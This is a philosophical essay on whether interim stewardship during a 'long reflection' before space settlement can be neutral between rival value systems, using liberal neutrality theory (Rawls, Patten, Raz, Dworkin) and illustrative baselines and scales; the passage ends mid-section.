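# Can interim stewardship of the long-term future be neutral between rival values?

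## The long reflection and the demand for a neutral steward

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, having made the risk of global catastrophe very low, works out what is valuable before taking irreversible steps. Its best-known proponents are the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. They most want to postpone the settlement of space. MacAskill points out in *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, and whoever divides them up could shape the future for a very long time.

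During such a period, someone would have to hold the resources, set the terms of debate and decide when the debate is over. Here, "the steward" means whatever fills this role, whether one world body, a treaty or a loose set of courts and agencies. The people living under the steward would hold rival value systems, meaning views of what makes the future good or bad, and it is natural to ask the steward to favour none of them. Political philosophers have long argued over a smaller version of this request, asking whether a liberal state can be neutral between its citizens' conceptions of the good, meaning their views of what makes a life worth living. A steward would face the same difficulty with more at stake and less chance of correcting a mistake.

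### What Ord and MacAskill propose

In *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's survival and long-term potential, Ord sets out a three-phase strategy in which humanity reaches existential security, holds the long reflection, and then achieves its potential. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he puts this in everyday terms, saying that humanity should put out the fires, fit the alarms and sprinklers, and only then decide what to do with its resources.

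Existential security has a fairly exact sense, which *What is existential security?* explains with long quotations from the book. The risk of catastrophe need not be zero, but the total over all future centuries has to stay small. Ord's example starts from a risk of 1% per century. If that figure never falls, humanity lasts another hundred centuries on average. If instead each century's risk is a tenth smaller than the last, the chance of never suffering such a catastrophe is

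(1 − 0.01) × (1 − 0.009) × (1 − 0.0081) × … ≈ 0.905.

Reflection comes second because a civilisation facing a constant 1% existential risk per century would have only about a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of surviving ten thousand years of deliberation.

Ord gives the long reflection an aim and two fallbacks, in a passage quoted in *Reading List Preview* (2022), a blogger's notes on the idea. Ideally, humanity finds the true answer to which future is best, if moral questions have true answers. Failing that, it finds the answer people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If some disputes survive even that, it looks for the best conciliation between the remaining views; Ord's endnote considers deals that would divide the galaxies between different worldviews. Under this last fallback, the parties may still disagree when the period ends, so the steward cannot count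 on eventual agreement to excuse any bias the rules had along the way.

The longest and shortest proposals for the length of the long reflection differ by a factor of more than ten million. Ord guessed at centuries or more, and told Wiblin and colleagues that the period could last as long as it needs to. In 2018, MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another interview that year he suggested perhaps a million years. Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, sets these figures beside more recent ones and has the impression that thinkers in the field now take periods of weeks or months seriously.

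The shrinkage comes from an assumption about AI. *For A Deep Reflection*, a 2026 essay defending the idea, suggests that AI-assisted thinking might achieve more in a few years than unaided humans could in a thousand. It adds that Ord never meant the long reflection as a very exact plan, and that freezing progress for a millennium is untenable anyway. Torges agrees that AI can speed up learning, in the sense of forming more accurate beliefs, but holds that people's values still change at a human pace. That distinction seems fair, and it means the right length depends on what the reflection is supposed to change.

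During the long reflection, people could still do things that they can undo or that they already have good reason to be confident about. Ord requires only that humanity be confident about the broad shape of its goal before each irreversible step, not that it finish the whole inquiry before anyone acts. Redesigning human biology would be one such step. Another is settling other star systems, which MacAskill singles out in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), suggesting a wait of many centuries. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a critical post about that book, treats harsh limits on economic growth as a natural reading of the proposal, while granting that MacAskill does not clearly call for them. The narrower reading is closer to what both philosophers wrote, but it still rules out a great deal, because someone has to decide which steps count as irreversible.

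MacAskill has since described the long reflection as one version of a broader idea, viatopia, which could take other forms. *Viatopia* (Forethought, January 2026), which he wrote as a guide to the transition to AI far more capable than people, defines it as an intermediate state in which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what such a future would be like. MacAskill contrasts viatopianism with utopianism, which picks an ideal society and aims straight at it, and with what the futurist Kevin Kelly called protopianism, which fixes the most urgent problems one at a time with no larger destination. A viatopian tries to get society into a good position to choose by securing things useful to any society, much as a teenager with no career in mind can still see the point of a good education.

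In *Better Futures*, a collection written partly with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) counts a future as "near-best" if it has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, which he defines as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. He deliberately leaves open whose measure of value to use, because he wants to describe the waystation without knowing the destination. But people with different measures may disagree about whether a given society is on track at all. And a waystation that helps people pursue many different goals is of less obvious use to someone whose values oppose the waystation itself.

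### Three kinds of interim rule

An interim rule is a rule in force only during the long reflection. Some interim rules govern resource ownership, and Forethought lists several options: a ban on owning certain kinds or quantities of space resources, a requirement that many states approve any claim, or a restriction that takes effect only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. These options respond to the worry that whoever first captures the sun's output would have about a billion times the energy that reaches Earth as sunlight, and could outgrow every rival without fighting, ending the reflection before it had properly begun.

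Other interim rules govern who takes part in deliberation, how they may persuade one another, and the social conditions around the debate. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* quotes a few from MacAskill's book. People should be fairly free to migrate, because where they move is some evidence of which societies are better for them. Lying and brainwashing should be discouraged, especially when people in power do them. No culture should become strong enough to conquer the rest, which might even require capping the population of any single country.

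The long reflection also needs a stopping rule, the condition under which it ends and people may commit resources. Ord's fallback positions make this rule harder to write. According to the review of *The Precipice* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, even if ethics never yields certainty or consensus, humanity could at least work out how much of either is enough. Some critics doubt that the period would ever end.

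Intelsat, an example Forethought cites, is a modest precedent for governing by interim rules. This international project built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with explicitly interim agreements, opened talks on definitive ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But Intelsat's members all wanted a working satellite network, and the parties to a long reflection would have no such shared goal.

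The demand for neutrality comes from that difference. The people bound by the rules disagree about the question the period is meant to settle. If a rule favours one answer, the outcome depends partly on the rule, and the losers can fairly say that nobody out-argued them. People who expected to lose would also have a motive to seize what they could before the rules took effect. The result may be permanent, whereas in ordinary politics the losing side can campaign for repeal at the next election.

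Another reason for neutrality is that the steward might be wrong. *For A Deep Reflection* notes that if people had settled the stars a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them. A steward who wrote today's favourite values into the interim rules would run the same kind of risk. MacAskill made a similar point in 2018, saying that the set-up should commit only to things that look good on almost any moral view, and not to any particular moral method.

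In *The Precipice*, Ord adopts the perspective of humanity, asking what humanity would do if it acted as a single coordinated agent. This framing can hide the problem, because a single agent has no rival parties to be fair to. When Koehler asked whether the long reflection would in practice look more like politics, Ord conceded to Wiblin and colleagues that people would probably fight over it, and hoped for a quiet period beforehand in which careful conversation could start. *Reading List Preview* questions the word "we", since the people who take part in the reflection may be a small part of humanity. They may also come to attribute all disagreement to a lack of reflection, and so lose sympathy with anyone who disagrees. If so, some people could call even the choice to hold a long reflection partisan.

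### Five value systems

Five groups illustrate the rival values. Expansionists want as many happy lives as possible across the reachable universe. Suffering-focused people put preventing suffering first, and see a vast future mainly as a place where vast misery might occur. Preservationists want the universe beyond Earth left untouched. Traditionalists believe that tradition or revelation has already supplied the answers. Present-focused people give most weight to those now alive.

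Even closely related moral theories can disagree about whether a future is good or bad. *For A Deep Reflection* gives the example of totalism, which is roughly the expansionists' theory, and critical-level views. Totalism values a population at the sum of each person's lifetime welfare, *w*. A critical-level view first subtracts a fixed threshold, *c*, from each person's welfare, so its total is the sum of (*w* − *c*). If a trillion people each have a welfare of 1 and the threshold is 2, their future is worth plus one trillion under totalism and minus one trillion under the critical-level view. Both theories count only welfare, and the five value systems differ more than these two theories do.

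The rival views also bear on different interim rules. Expansionists and preservationists clash over holding resources in reserve, which expansionists see as a delay and preservationists see as how things ought to stay. Suffering-focused people will scrutinize the stopping rule, because it decides whether large-scale settlement goes ahead while the danger of large-scale suffering remains. They think the usual weights given to suffering are too low; MacAskill, who takes such risks seriously without putting them first, tentatively estimates that bads like suffering deserve four to ten times the weight of goods like happiness.

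Traditionalists object to deliberation itself. To them, the long reflection reopens questions that are already settled, and rules that reward novel arguments seem designed to produce different answers. Present-focused people could accept a delay of some months, but a delay of ten thousand years would outlast everyone they chiefly care about, unless medicine extended lives enormously. They might reasonably ask why the resources should not go to curing diseases now.

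These types are simplified, and real people combine them. A traditionalist, for example, may believe on religious grounds that humans should not expand into space. A steward might give weight to a value system because people hold it or because it may be right. The second reason comes from moral uncertainty (being unsure which moral view is correct), and it can apply even to a view with hardly any adherents. Two stewards could therefore both claim to be neutral but weight the five types very differently, if one went by number of adherents and the other by the probability of being right.

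### Three tests of a coherent ideal

An ideal of neutrality could fail a steward in several distinct ways. First, its definition might contradict itself, like an instruction to an umpire to award every disputed point to both players and to neither. No steward could satisfy such a definition, whatever the facts, so the first test is whether the definition is consistent.

The second test is whether at least one feasible set of rules meets the ideal. Rules are feasible if people could write them down and enforce them with the knowledge and powers they would actually have. An ideal can be consistent and still fail this test. For example, someone could consistently want a meeting at an hour when everybody on Earth has daylight, but no such hour exists because the sun lights only about half the planet at a time.

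The third test is whether the ideal can be used to distinguish better rules from worse ones. "Give each value system what it deserves" is consistent and, in a sense, easy to meet, but each of the five parties could use it to justify its own favourite rules, so it wouldn't help a steward choose between two drafts of a treaty.

An ideal that can't be achieved may still guide choices. No bearing is frictionless, but engineers can tell which of two bearings has less friction. Similarly, a form of neutrality that no set of rules fully achieves could still be useful if it let us rank the imperfect ones. It would be much less useful if every set of rules fell short in ways that nobody could compare.

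Each test needs a definition of "neutral", and the word has more than one meaning. Suppose the steward bans settlement beyond Earth for a century, purely to buy time for thought. The ban still gives the preservationists exactly what they want during that time. Whether that makes the ban partial depends on what the other four parties meant by neutrality when they asked for it.

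## Four meanings of neutrality: aim, justification, effect and treatment

People who call the century-long ban on settlement unfair may be objecting to the steward's reasons for it, to the terms it sets for each party, or to the advantage it ends up giving preservationists. A rule can be open to one of these objections but not the others. Philosophers learned to separate them in debates about churches, schools and taxes, and most of their distinctions also apply to a steward.

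### From religious toleration to neutrality

The liberal ideal of neutrality grew out of religious toleration. Liberal Currents' *Defending Neutrality* begins its account with the conflicts between Catholics and Protestants in seventeenth-century Europe. Writers such as Pierre Bayle and John Locke defended toleration on principle, but governments accepted it mainly because they had to. Much later, some liberals wanted states to show the same restraint in disputes about contraception, divorce and pornography. Richard Arneson, a critic of these liberals, writes in *Liberal neutrality on the good* (2003) that they see neutrality as the right generalisation of religious tolerance to every controversy about what makes a life worth living.

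The idea of neutrality flourished briefly in the 1970s and 1980s, as Alan Patten recalls in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), but has since lost favour even among liberals. Ronald Dworkin, in *Liberalism* (1978), gave neutrality between conceptions of the good a prominent place in his theory of what liberalism is. Charles Larmore, in *Patterns of Moral Complexity* (1987), counted a political decision as neutral only if it could be justified without presuming that one conception of the good is intrinsically superior. Bruce Ackerman went furthest, trying to build a theory of justice on neutrality in *Social Justice in the Liberal State* (1980). Under his principle, a reason for using power is unacceptable if it requires the powerful to claim that their conception of the good is better than a fellow citizen's, or that they are intrinsically superior people.

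Dworkin reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in January 1983 and thought Ackerman was asking too much of the principle. In one of Ackerman's examples, settlers on an uninhabited planet begin with equal shares of its resources. One of them, Manic, turns a share into a fortune and wants to leave it to Manic junior. Another settler's child asks why the next generation shouldn't also get an equal start, and Ackerman has Manic fall silent. Dworkin replies that Manic has a good answer, which is that people may do as they like with what they have fairly earned. That answer may be wrong, but it doesn't rank anybody's way of life. So the principle rules out some arguments about who should own a planet but doesn't settle how to divide it.

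Dworkin also limited what liberals have to be neutral about. They must not prefer one kind of life to another, but they may have opinions about what makes a good society, and may want its people to be happy rather than miserable. A steward can't simply adopt this limit, because expansionists and suffering-focused people disagree about how much happiness the future should contain and how much misery is acceptable to achieve it. Neutrality between value systems therefore has to include questions that Dworkin deliberately left out.

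Dworkin points out, though, that neutrality would defeat itself if it ruled out every appeal to justice, because liberalism is also a theory of justice. A steward likewise needs some view of what is fair between the parties, while taking no side on what makes the future good. A steward has more trouble than a state in separating fairness from the good, because a value system may include its own account of justice.

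### Rawls on procedure, aim and effect

In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good* (1988), John Rawls answered critics who thought that a liberal theory of justice must either do without ideas of the good or be biased towards individualism. He later reworked the essay as a lecture in *Political Liberalism*. *Lecture V* (2010), a student's summary of that lecture, sets out the senses of neutrality he distinguished.

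A procedure is procedurally neutral if people can justify it without appealing to any moral values, or by appealing only to neutral ones, of which impartiality is the obvious candidate. Tossing a coin between two claimants comes close. Rawls did not claim this kind of neutrality for his theory, justice as fairness. He looked instead for an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people with different religious and moral doctrines could each endorse.

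Neutrality of aim concerns what institutions and policies are for. It can mean that citizens may pursue any conception of the good that does not violate the principles of justice, or that the state does not set out to promote any particular doctrine. Rawls thought his theory could satisfy both. He rejected a stronger demand, that the state do nothing to make people more likely to accept one conception than another. This demand concerns effects rather than aims, and Rawls thought no just constitution could meet it, because basic institutions always influence which doctrines gain followers over time.

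Rawls's example of schooling shows how aim and effect can differ. He wanted all children to learn their constitutional and civic rights, including children in religious sects that shun the modern world. The aim is to prepare future citizens and to make sure that nobody stays in a sect out of ignorance. Some children will presumably leave who would otherwise have stayed. Rawls did not consider this unfair, since he held that every political order has some influence of this sort. A doctrine may lose ground because it conflicts directly with justice, or because people don't adopt it even though the state permits it.

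Under a steward, an expansionist faction that wanted to launch its ships tomorrow would be in open conflict with the rules. Traditionalists whose grandchildren drifted away after years of public debate would not be in conflict with the rules, but they would have lost followers under them. Rawls's argument only partly answers these traditionalists. If every set of rules influences belief, they can't object merely because the steward's rules do, but they can still ask why the steward chose these rules over others that would have weakened their tradition less.

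Rawls also offered a way of keeping rival views out of the justification of basic principles. In his thought experiment, people choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing which conception of the good is theirs. *Neutrality* (2015), an entry in a Cambridge lexicon of Rawls's terms, explains that the case for the principles then doesn't presuppose that any such conception is true. Patten quotes the philosopher Thomas Nagel's objection that the set-up already assumes an individualist ideal, on which the best thing to wish for is to follow one's own path unimpeded, within the limits of other people's rights. A traditionalist could similarly object that a steward who drafted the interim rules from behind a veil, as if they didn't know the truth, would already be treating the truth as an open question.

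### Intentions, policies and effects

Patten arranges the meanings using a schema in which the state, with intentions I, adopts policy P, which will foreseeably have effects E. A person can look for neutrality in the intentions, the policy or the effects. This gives four meanings because an intention includes both an aim (the state of affairs someone is trying to bring about) and a justification (the fundamental reason for acting). Here are the four meanings, with a steward in place of the state and value systems in place of conceptions of the good.

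| Meaning | Part of the schema | The steward is neutral if |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrality of aim | I | it adopts no rule in order to make a particular value system more or less successful |
| Neutrality of justification | I | it rests no rule on a judgement that one value system is better than another |
| Neutrality of treatment | P | its rules give rival value systems equal accommodation, whatever success each then has |
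| Neutrality of effect | E | compared with a baseline, its rules taken together help or hinder every value system to the same degree |

A policy "accommodates" a view, in Patten's term, if it can make the view more successful when combined with whatever else the view's holders need. The baseline is the situation we compare the rules' results with.

Neutrality of aim and neutrality of justification usually go together, but a policy can have one without the other. Suppose only a few thousand preservationists remain, and the steward subsidises their newspapers because it thinks more views improve a debate. The subsidy fails neutrality of aim because it is meant to make preservationism more successful. It passes neutrality of justification because the steward would do the same for any dwindling view and has not judged whether this one is right. Suppose the steward also puts up a monument to the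 first expansionists because it believes they were right, without hoping or expecting that the monument will win anyone over. The monument passes neutrality of aim but fails neutrality of justification.

### An official value system

Patten objects that both of these meanings permit too much. His example is an established church, which most people would consider the plainest case of a state taking sides. If legislators give one religion special privileges because they believe it is true, they violate both neutrality of aim and neutrality of justification. But suppose they have no idea whether it is true, and they establish it because most citizens belong to it. They expect those citizens to see the state as more legitimate, and so to be easier to govern, if the state ties itself to their church. Their aim is then public authority, and their justification is that authority is useful, so establishing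 the church is neutral in both senses.

A steward could do the same thing. Suppose 60% of humanity are expansionists, and the steward fears that the long reflection will collapse within a generation unless most people feel some loyalty to it. The steward makes expansionism the official value system. The treaty's preamble names the spread of happy life as humanity's purpose, and anyone taking public office swears an oath to it. The steward has no opinion on whether expansionism is correct. It wants only stability, and would have picked preservationism if the preservationists had been the 60%. It is therefore neutral in the two meanings based on intention, even though a preservationist must swear the oath to become a judge.

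A defender of neutrality of aim might reply that the steward *is* trying to make expansionism more successful, as a means to stability. That would be right if the plan worked by winning converts, but it could work just as well without changing anyone's mind, because the existing majority's loyalty would be enough. Counting means as well as ends as aims would therefore rule out some official value systems, but not this one.

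The example seems to show only that good motives aren't enough. But it is a stronger objection to a steward than to an ordinary state, because citizens can disestablish a church later, whereas a steward's official value system could shape choices that nobody can reverse.

### Equal success and equal terms

If the official value system is objectionable because it gives one side an advantage, the natural response is to judge neutrality by results. Patten distinguishes two kinds of success for a view. Popularity is how many adherents it has, and realizability is how easily people can pursue it and live by it. For a value system, realizability has to include how easily its holders can bring about the kind of future they favour.

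The two measures can give opposite results. After a century without space settlement, preservationism might have lost half its adherents, although the planets and stars were still as preservationists want them. Expansionism might have doubled its following, although none of its new adherents could leave the solar system. Expansionism would have done better by popularity and preservationism by realizability, so anyone who promises equal effects has to say which measure they mean.

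Patten thinks that neutrality of effect rules out almost everything, whereas the intention-based meanings rule out too little. Dull or unpopular ways of life are harder to sustain when people have basic liberties than when the law locks people into them. A fair distribution of wealth makes life harder for people with expensive tastes. Liberals know this and don't think they owe the losers any special compensation. Equal effects are also hard to define, because the definition needs a baseline and a way to compare one view's gains with another's.

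Patten's alternative is neutrality of treatment, which concerns what the state contributes. He compares the state to a philanthropist with two worthy projects to fund. Suppose the philanthropist has $100,000 to give, and the projects would do equally well if one got $80,000 and the other $20,000. A philanthropist who cares about equal success will divide the money that way, while one who cares about equal treatment will give each project $50,000 and accept that one will do better.

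Two of Patten's cases show how neutrality of treatment differs from the other meanings. In one, the state taxes the goods that people need for one conception of the good at 15% and the goods they need for a rival conception at 25%. That is unequal treatment even if legislators only wanted revenue and neither view gains or loses adherents. In the other, a local authority opens a field to any group that signs up to play a team sport. Many residents want to play softball, but only a handful want to play cricket, too few for a proper game. The treatment is equal, even though the policy makes softball much easier to play and cricket hardly any easier.

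Treatment may not be distinct from effect, because a policy counts as accommodating a view only if it tends to help that view succeed. Patten answers that money matters to a project only because of what it can achieve, yet anyone can count the dollars without waiting to see what they achieve. This answer works for dollars, tax rates and access to a field, but he claims only that such a measure exists in some cases, and some of a steward's rules will be harder to measure. A ban on settlement, for example, gives the preservationists something they want and stops the expansionists from doing something they want, but there is no obvious unit for measuring how much it accommodates each. Even where equal treatment can be measured, whether fairness requires it depends on a wider theory of just shares.

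### An equal slot for every value system

Suppose the steward sets up a public assembly, broadcast everywhere, in which supporters of each of the five value systems get one hour a month to make their case however they like. The rule is neutral in aim because the steward wants the public to be well informed and isn't trying to help any side. It is neutral in justification because its rationale, that people decide better once they have heard every side, doesn't rank any value system above another. It is also neutral in treatment because every side gets the same amount of time on the same channel.

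Suppose the assembly runs for ten years. At the start, 200 of every thousand people hold each of the five views. By the end, 320 are expansionists, 90 are traditionalists, and the other 590 are divided among the remaining three views. The expansionists gained because their speakers were more persuasive. Measured by popularity, the assembly's effects on the five views are very unequal. If the stopping rule involves a vote, the effects will also be unequal when measured by realizability, because the larger party will find it easier to get the future it wants.

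Which tests of neutrality the rule passes depends on details that viewers of the broadcast would never see. For example, if the steward had chosen long televised speeches because advisers said expansionists were good at them, the same rule would fail neutrality of aim.

The steward should also avoid justifying equal hours by saying that all five views are equally good. Dworkin, in his New York Review of Books essay, found a similar ambiguity in Ackerman's slogan that each citizen is at least as good as any other. As a political principle, the slogan means that nobody may use the superiority of their own ideals as an argument for getting more, which people with strong convictions can all accept. It can also mean that the ideals themselves are equally good, which only thoroughgoing sceptics could accept. A traditionalist who thinks the other four views are wrong can agree to equal hours, but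 can't agree that the five views are equally sound.

Equal treatment requires somebody to decide what counts as one value system. If every value system gets an equal slot and the expansionists split into ten schools, each with its own doctrine about the ideal size of a population, they could ask for ten hours a month. The steward could allot time by number of adherents instead, but then a view with six adherents would get almost none. Even with a full hour, those six might, like the cricketers, have nobody able to fill it.

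To equalise the effects, the steward would have to intervene, for example by giving the traditionalists two hours, cutting the expansionists to thirty minutes, and adjusting the times again whenever the numbers changed. This is unequal treatment. It also fails neutrality of aim, at least if means count as well as ends, because the steward is lengthening the traditionalists' slot to make traditionalism more successful. Patten's definition of neutral effects allows such offsetting policies, so the conflict is already present in the definition. A steward can be neutral in both aim and effect only when its rules happen to have equal effects without correction. And if the expansionists were winning because they had better arguments, the correction would undo some of what people were meant to learn from the reflection.

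### What each meaning requires of a steward

A steward committed to neutrality of aim must not make rules in order to help or harm a particular value system. Outsiders would struggle to check this. Liberal Currents argues that states are collections of interest groups with no collective intentions, so what matters is how a state acts, not why. That conclusion seems hasty, since a legislature can leave ample evidence of a law's purpose. But if the steward is a treaty among two hundred governments, each may have signed for a different purpose, and there may be no single aim to examine.

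Neutrality of justification is easier to check, because a steward can publish its reasons and remove any that rank one value system above another. How strict this test is depends on whether the published reason has to be the real one. Patten's account allows for policies that appropriate reasons "could" support as well as those they do support, and a steward could defend nearly any rule under that looser standard. Liberal Currents instead calls a law neutral between two people when it fits both their perspectives. By this test, which requires no inquiry into motives, a ban on pork would be neutral between Jews and Muslims, but it would stop being neutral once the community included someone who wanted to eat pork. A steward would find the test harder to meet, because it has at least five parties to satisfy and some of them want opposite things.

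To be neutral in treatment, the steward would have to list everything its rules grant or withhold, such as money, airtime, permissions and legal status. It would also have to decide which value systems count as separate and give each an equal amount, in units that all of them recognise. It could then let the debate continue, even if one view attracted most of the adherents.

Neutrality of effect would take far more work. The steward would have to forecast how each value system would fare under the rules and under the baseline, compare the gains and losses, and compensate whoever had done worse. Because people would keep changing their minds, the steward would have to continue this until the long reflection ended.

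## Equal effects: the problems of baseline and comparison

Few philosophers still ask a state to have equal effects on its citizens' conceptions of the good, but the idea appeals to people whose own conceptions lose out. A preservationist who watches miners break up the asteroids will be little consoled to learn that the steward meant no harm and gave every view an equal hearing.

The case against neutrality of effect has three premises. First, almost every rule improves some views' prospects more than others'. Second, measuring how much a rule helps or hinders a view requires a baseline, and several plausible baselines give different answers. Third, value systems share no common unit, so a steward can't tell whether two gains are equal without a comparison scale, which converts gains as measured by one value system into gains as measured by another.

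Some notation shows where the choices come in. Let v₁(X) and v₂(X) be the scores that two value systems give to an outcome X. Let R be the expected outcome under the steward's rules, and B the baseline. The rules are neutral in effect between the two value systems if

k₁ × [v₁(R) − v₁(B)] = k₂ × [v₂(R) − v₂(B)],

where k₁ and k₂ are positive numbers that convert each view's scores into a common unit. With five value systems, all five of these products have to be equal. The steward can at least try to forecast R, but no forecast will supply B, k₁ or k₂.

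### Why almost every rule favours someone

Patten draws the first premise from Kymlicka's *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989) and Arneson's *Liberal neutrality on the good*. The premise holds even for the basic liberties. Kymlicka was defending neutrality against communitarian and republican critics, who thought the liberal state was biased towards individualistic lives. He argued that they had misread liberal theory. The premise helps his argument because unequal effects don't prove bias if neutrality never required equal effects.

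Interim rules would also affect rival views unequally. A guarantee that anyone may publish research would help views based on new evidence more than views based on scripture. A cap on the population of any one country, which MacAskill raises as a possibility, would most burden people who think that more happy lives make the world better.

How much this matters depends on which effects count. *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (Iwasa 2010) sets out two versions of the ideal from Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). The weaker version requires equal effects on people's ability to realize their values, and the stronger one also requires equal effects on how popular those values are. Wojciech Sadurski, a critic of Raz, considers the stronger version impossible and the weaker one realistic. People hold a long reflection partly to change their minds, so the stronger version would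 also be perverse for a steward, and only the weaker one is worth testing.

Liberals' refusal to compensate the losers shows that they reject a duty to equalise effects, but it might still be possible to carry out that duty. A rule with unequal effects can also belong to a set of rules whose effects balance, so the premise does not show that equal effects are impossible.

Iwasa uses a simple model to argue that balance is out of reach. Suppose people want different amounts of one measurable good, and too much is as bad as too little. One person wants −4 and another wants 6, so the state provides 1, which is five away from each. Then a third person arrives who wants 1. Providing 1 now favours the newcomer, and no other amount is equally far from all three. Iwasa concludes that with millions of people, the chance that a neutral amount exists is almost zero.

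But the state in this model has only one thing to adjust. If it could adjust two, and the three people's wishes didn't lie on a straight line, there would always be a combination equally far from all three, at the centre of the circle through their positions. Five parties would need four adjustable things. So the model is an argument for having enough different policies. It also shows another problem, that the state can get closer to neutrality by providing an absurd amount. If it provides 1,000, the three people are 1,004, 994 and 999 away from what they want, which is nearly equal in relative terms. As Iwasa says, nobody wants that. A policy can affect everyone equally by making them all equally miserable, so a steward couldn't care only about neutrality of effect.

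### Helping, hindering and today's distribution

Iwasa's model measures how far people are from what they want. Neutrality of effect concerns how far the state has moved them, which also depends on where they would otherwise have been. Raz tests this with the example of a war between Ethiopia and Somalia. Uruguay has no dealings with either country, but it could supply a commodity that one lacks and the other has in plenty. If withholding the commodity hinders the country that lacks it, Uruguay can be neutral only by starting to supply it. Yet most people would say Uruguay breaks its neutrality if it starts sending one side useful military materials after the fighting begins.

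Raz concludes that whether someone acts neutrally depends on the baseline, that different baselines always give conflicting judgements, and that there are no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to another. Iwasa takes this to show that neutrality is "chimerical".

Sadurski replies that both countries went to war with rational expectations about their allies and suppliers. Neither expected help from Uruguay, so Uruguay hinders neither by staying out. Iwasa objects that rational people can form different expectations in the same circumstances if they start from different assumptions. Sadurski seems right about Uruguay, because two countries with no links to it have little reason to count on its help. The long reflection is harder because it has no precedent, and what each party can reasonably expect depends on the rules the steward is likely to announce. Expansionists who have spent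 twenty years building ships will say that they expected to use them. If the steward honours that expectation, they will have improved their own baseline by rushing ahead.

*Rethinking neutrality* (Watson, 2021) tries to define neutral action coherently in terms of the actor's purposes and beliefs. On this account, people act non-neutrally if they act in order to help or hinder one party more than another, or if they believe their action is substantially likely to do so. People who cause unequal effects by accident are therefore excused, but a steward rarely would be, because it ought to commission forecasts of every major rule and so would have beliefs about the effects of nearly all of them. The steward would also need a baseline to know whether it expected to hinder anybody.

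The obvious baseline is the way things stand now. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls reliance on it "status quo neutrality", which Bennett (1994) discusses in a review essay on Sunstein's book *The Partial Constitution*. Another review, also titled *The Partial Constitution*, explains that Sunstein faults the US Supreme Court for using the status quo as a baseline when it judges what government does or fails to do. His reason, in a passage quoted in the Claremont Review of Books, is that government rules "constitute" the distribution of wealth and entitlements in the first place. A court that leaves the distribution alone therefore leaves earlier laws in force. Sunstein thinks American judges before the New Deal overlooked this because they took the common law to be part of nature. *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* examines this history, but the point about baselines holds whatever those judges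 believed.

A company that could launch settlers into space tomorrow owns its rockets under property law, uses patent law to keep rivals from copying them, and may have paid for them with government contracts. Its head start comes partly from earlier rules, so a steward who takes that head start as the baseline is relying on those rules.

"The way things stand now" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the universe's present state or its current trend. Nearly all of the universe is untouched today, which is almost exactly what preservationists want, but it may be heading towards settlement. Preservationists will prefer the present state as a baseline and expansionists will prefer the trend, and both can truthfully say they are only asking the steward to respect the status quo.

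Sunstein's argument shows that the status quo isn't the natural baseline, but it doesn't supply a replacement. Raz's claim that there are never rational grounds for choosing one baseline over another seems too strong. For example, nobody should accept a baseline set by what one faction would have seized by threatening the others. But ruling out the worst baselines still leaves several, and two are enough for the next example.

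### One moratorium, two baselines

Suppose the steward is considering a moratorium on settlement and wants to know how it will affect expansionists and preservationists. Forecasters estimate how the future will eventually turn out under three arrangements, and each party scores each result as a percentage of its own best outcome. The figures are invented.

| Arrangement | Expansionists | Preservationists |
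|---|---|---|
| Unregulated settlement | 50 | 10 |
| Equal division now | 40 | 40 |
| Moratorium | 60 | 20 |

Unregulated settlement is a wasteful race, so expansionists get only half of what they hoped for, and preservationists keep the few places that nobody tried to reach. Equal division gives each side half the reachable universe, minus the resources used to police the border. The moratorium leads to better-planned settlement, which helps the expansionists, and leaves more places untouched than unregulated settlement would.

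Compared with unregulated settlement, the moratorium is worth +10 to each side, so it is neutral. Compared with equal division, it is worth +20 to the expansionists and −20 to the preservationists. Compared with a universe left permanently untouched, which the expansionists score at 0 and the preservationists at 100, it is worth +60 to the expansionists and −80 to the preservationists. The forecasts and the parties' values are the same in all three comparisons.

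Each side will argue for the baseline that suits it. Expansionists will say that without a steward there would have been a race, so the race is the right comparison. Preservationists will say that nobody was entitled to win a race for things nobody owned, so the right comparison is an equal share. They disagree about who had a claim to what before the steward arrived, and neither side can settle that by measuring effects.

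Even the equal gains of ten points may not look fair. Raz discusses a case from the philosopher Alan Montefiore (1975) in which two children each ask their father to take their side in a quarrel. The older and stronger child will win whether the father refuses to intervene or helps both equally. Raz concludes that neutrality is different from fairness, and that acting neutrally can be unfair. Similarly, the moratorium adds ten points to each side, so the expansionists remain forty points ahead.

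"To the same degree" is also unclear. The expansionists' score rises by a fifth, from 50 to 60, while the preservationists' score doubles, from 10 to 20. A steward who compares ratios will conclude that the moratorium helps preservationists far more. Ratios make sense only if zero means the same kind of thing on both scales, as it does for weights but not for temperatures in Celsius, so comparing differences is safer. But even differences need a common unit. If the preservationists double all their numbers, their scores become 20, 80 and 40, and the moratorium is worth +20 to them and still only +10 to the expansionists. Their values have not changed, because the new numbers rank the three outcomes in the same order and keep the gaps in the same proportions.

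Compared with equal division, the expansionists gain and the preservationists lose. Rescaling can't make these effects equal, because multiplying a loss by a positive number never turns it into a gain. So even a steward who found the perfect scale would still face the baseline problem.

### Finding a common scale

Using percentages as the scale assumes that every view's best outcome matters equally. MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Ord compare assumptions of this kind in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, mainly in the context of moral uncertainty. Someone unsure which moral theory is right might choose the option with the highest expected "choice-worthiness", meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing it. To calculate this, they multiply each theory's score for an option by the probability that the theory is true, then add the results.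 The sum is meaningful only if the theories' scores are in the same unit.

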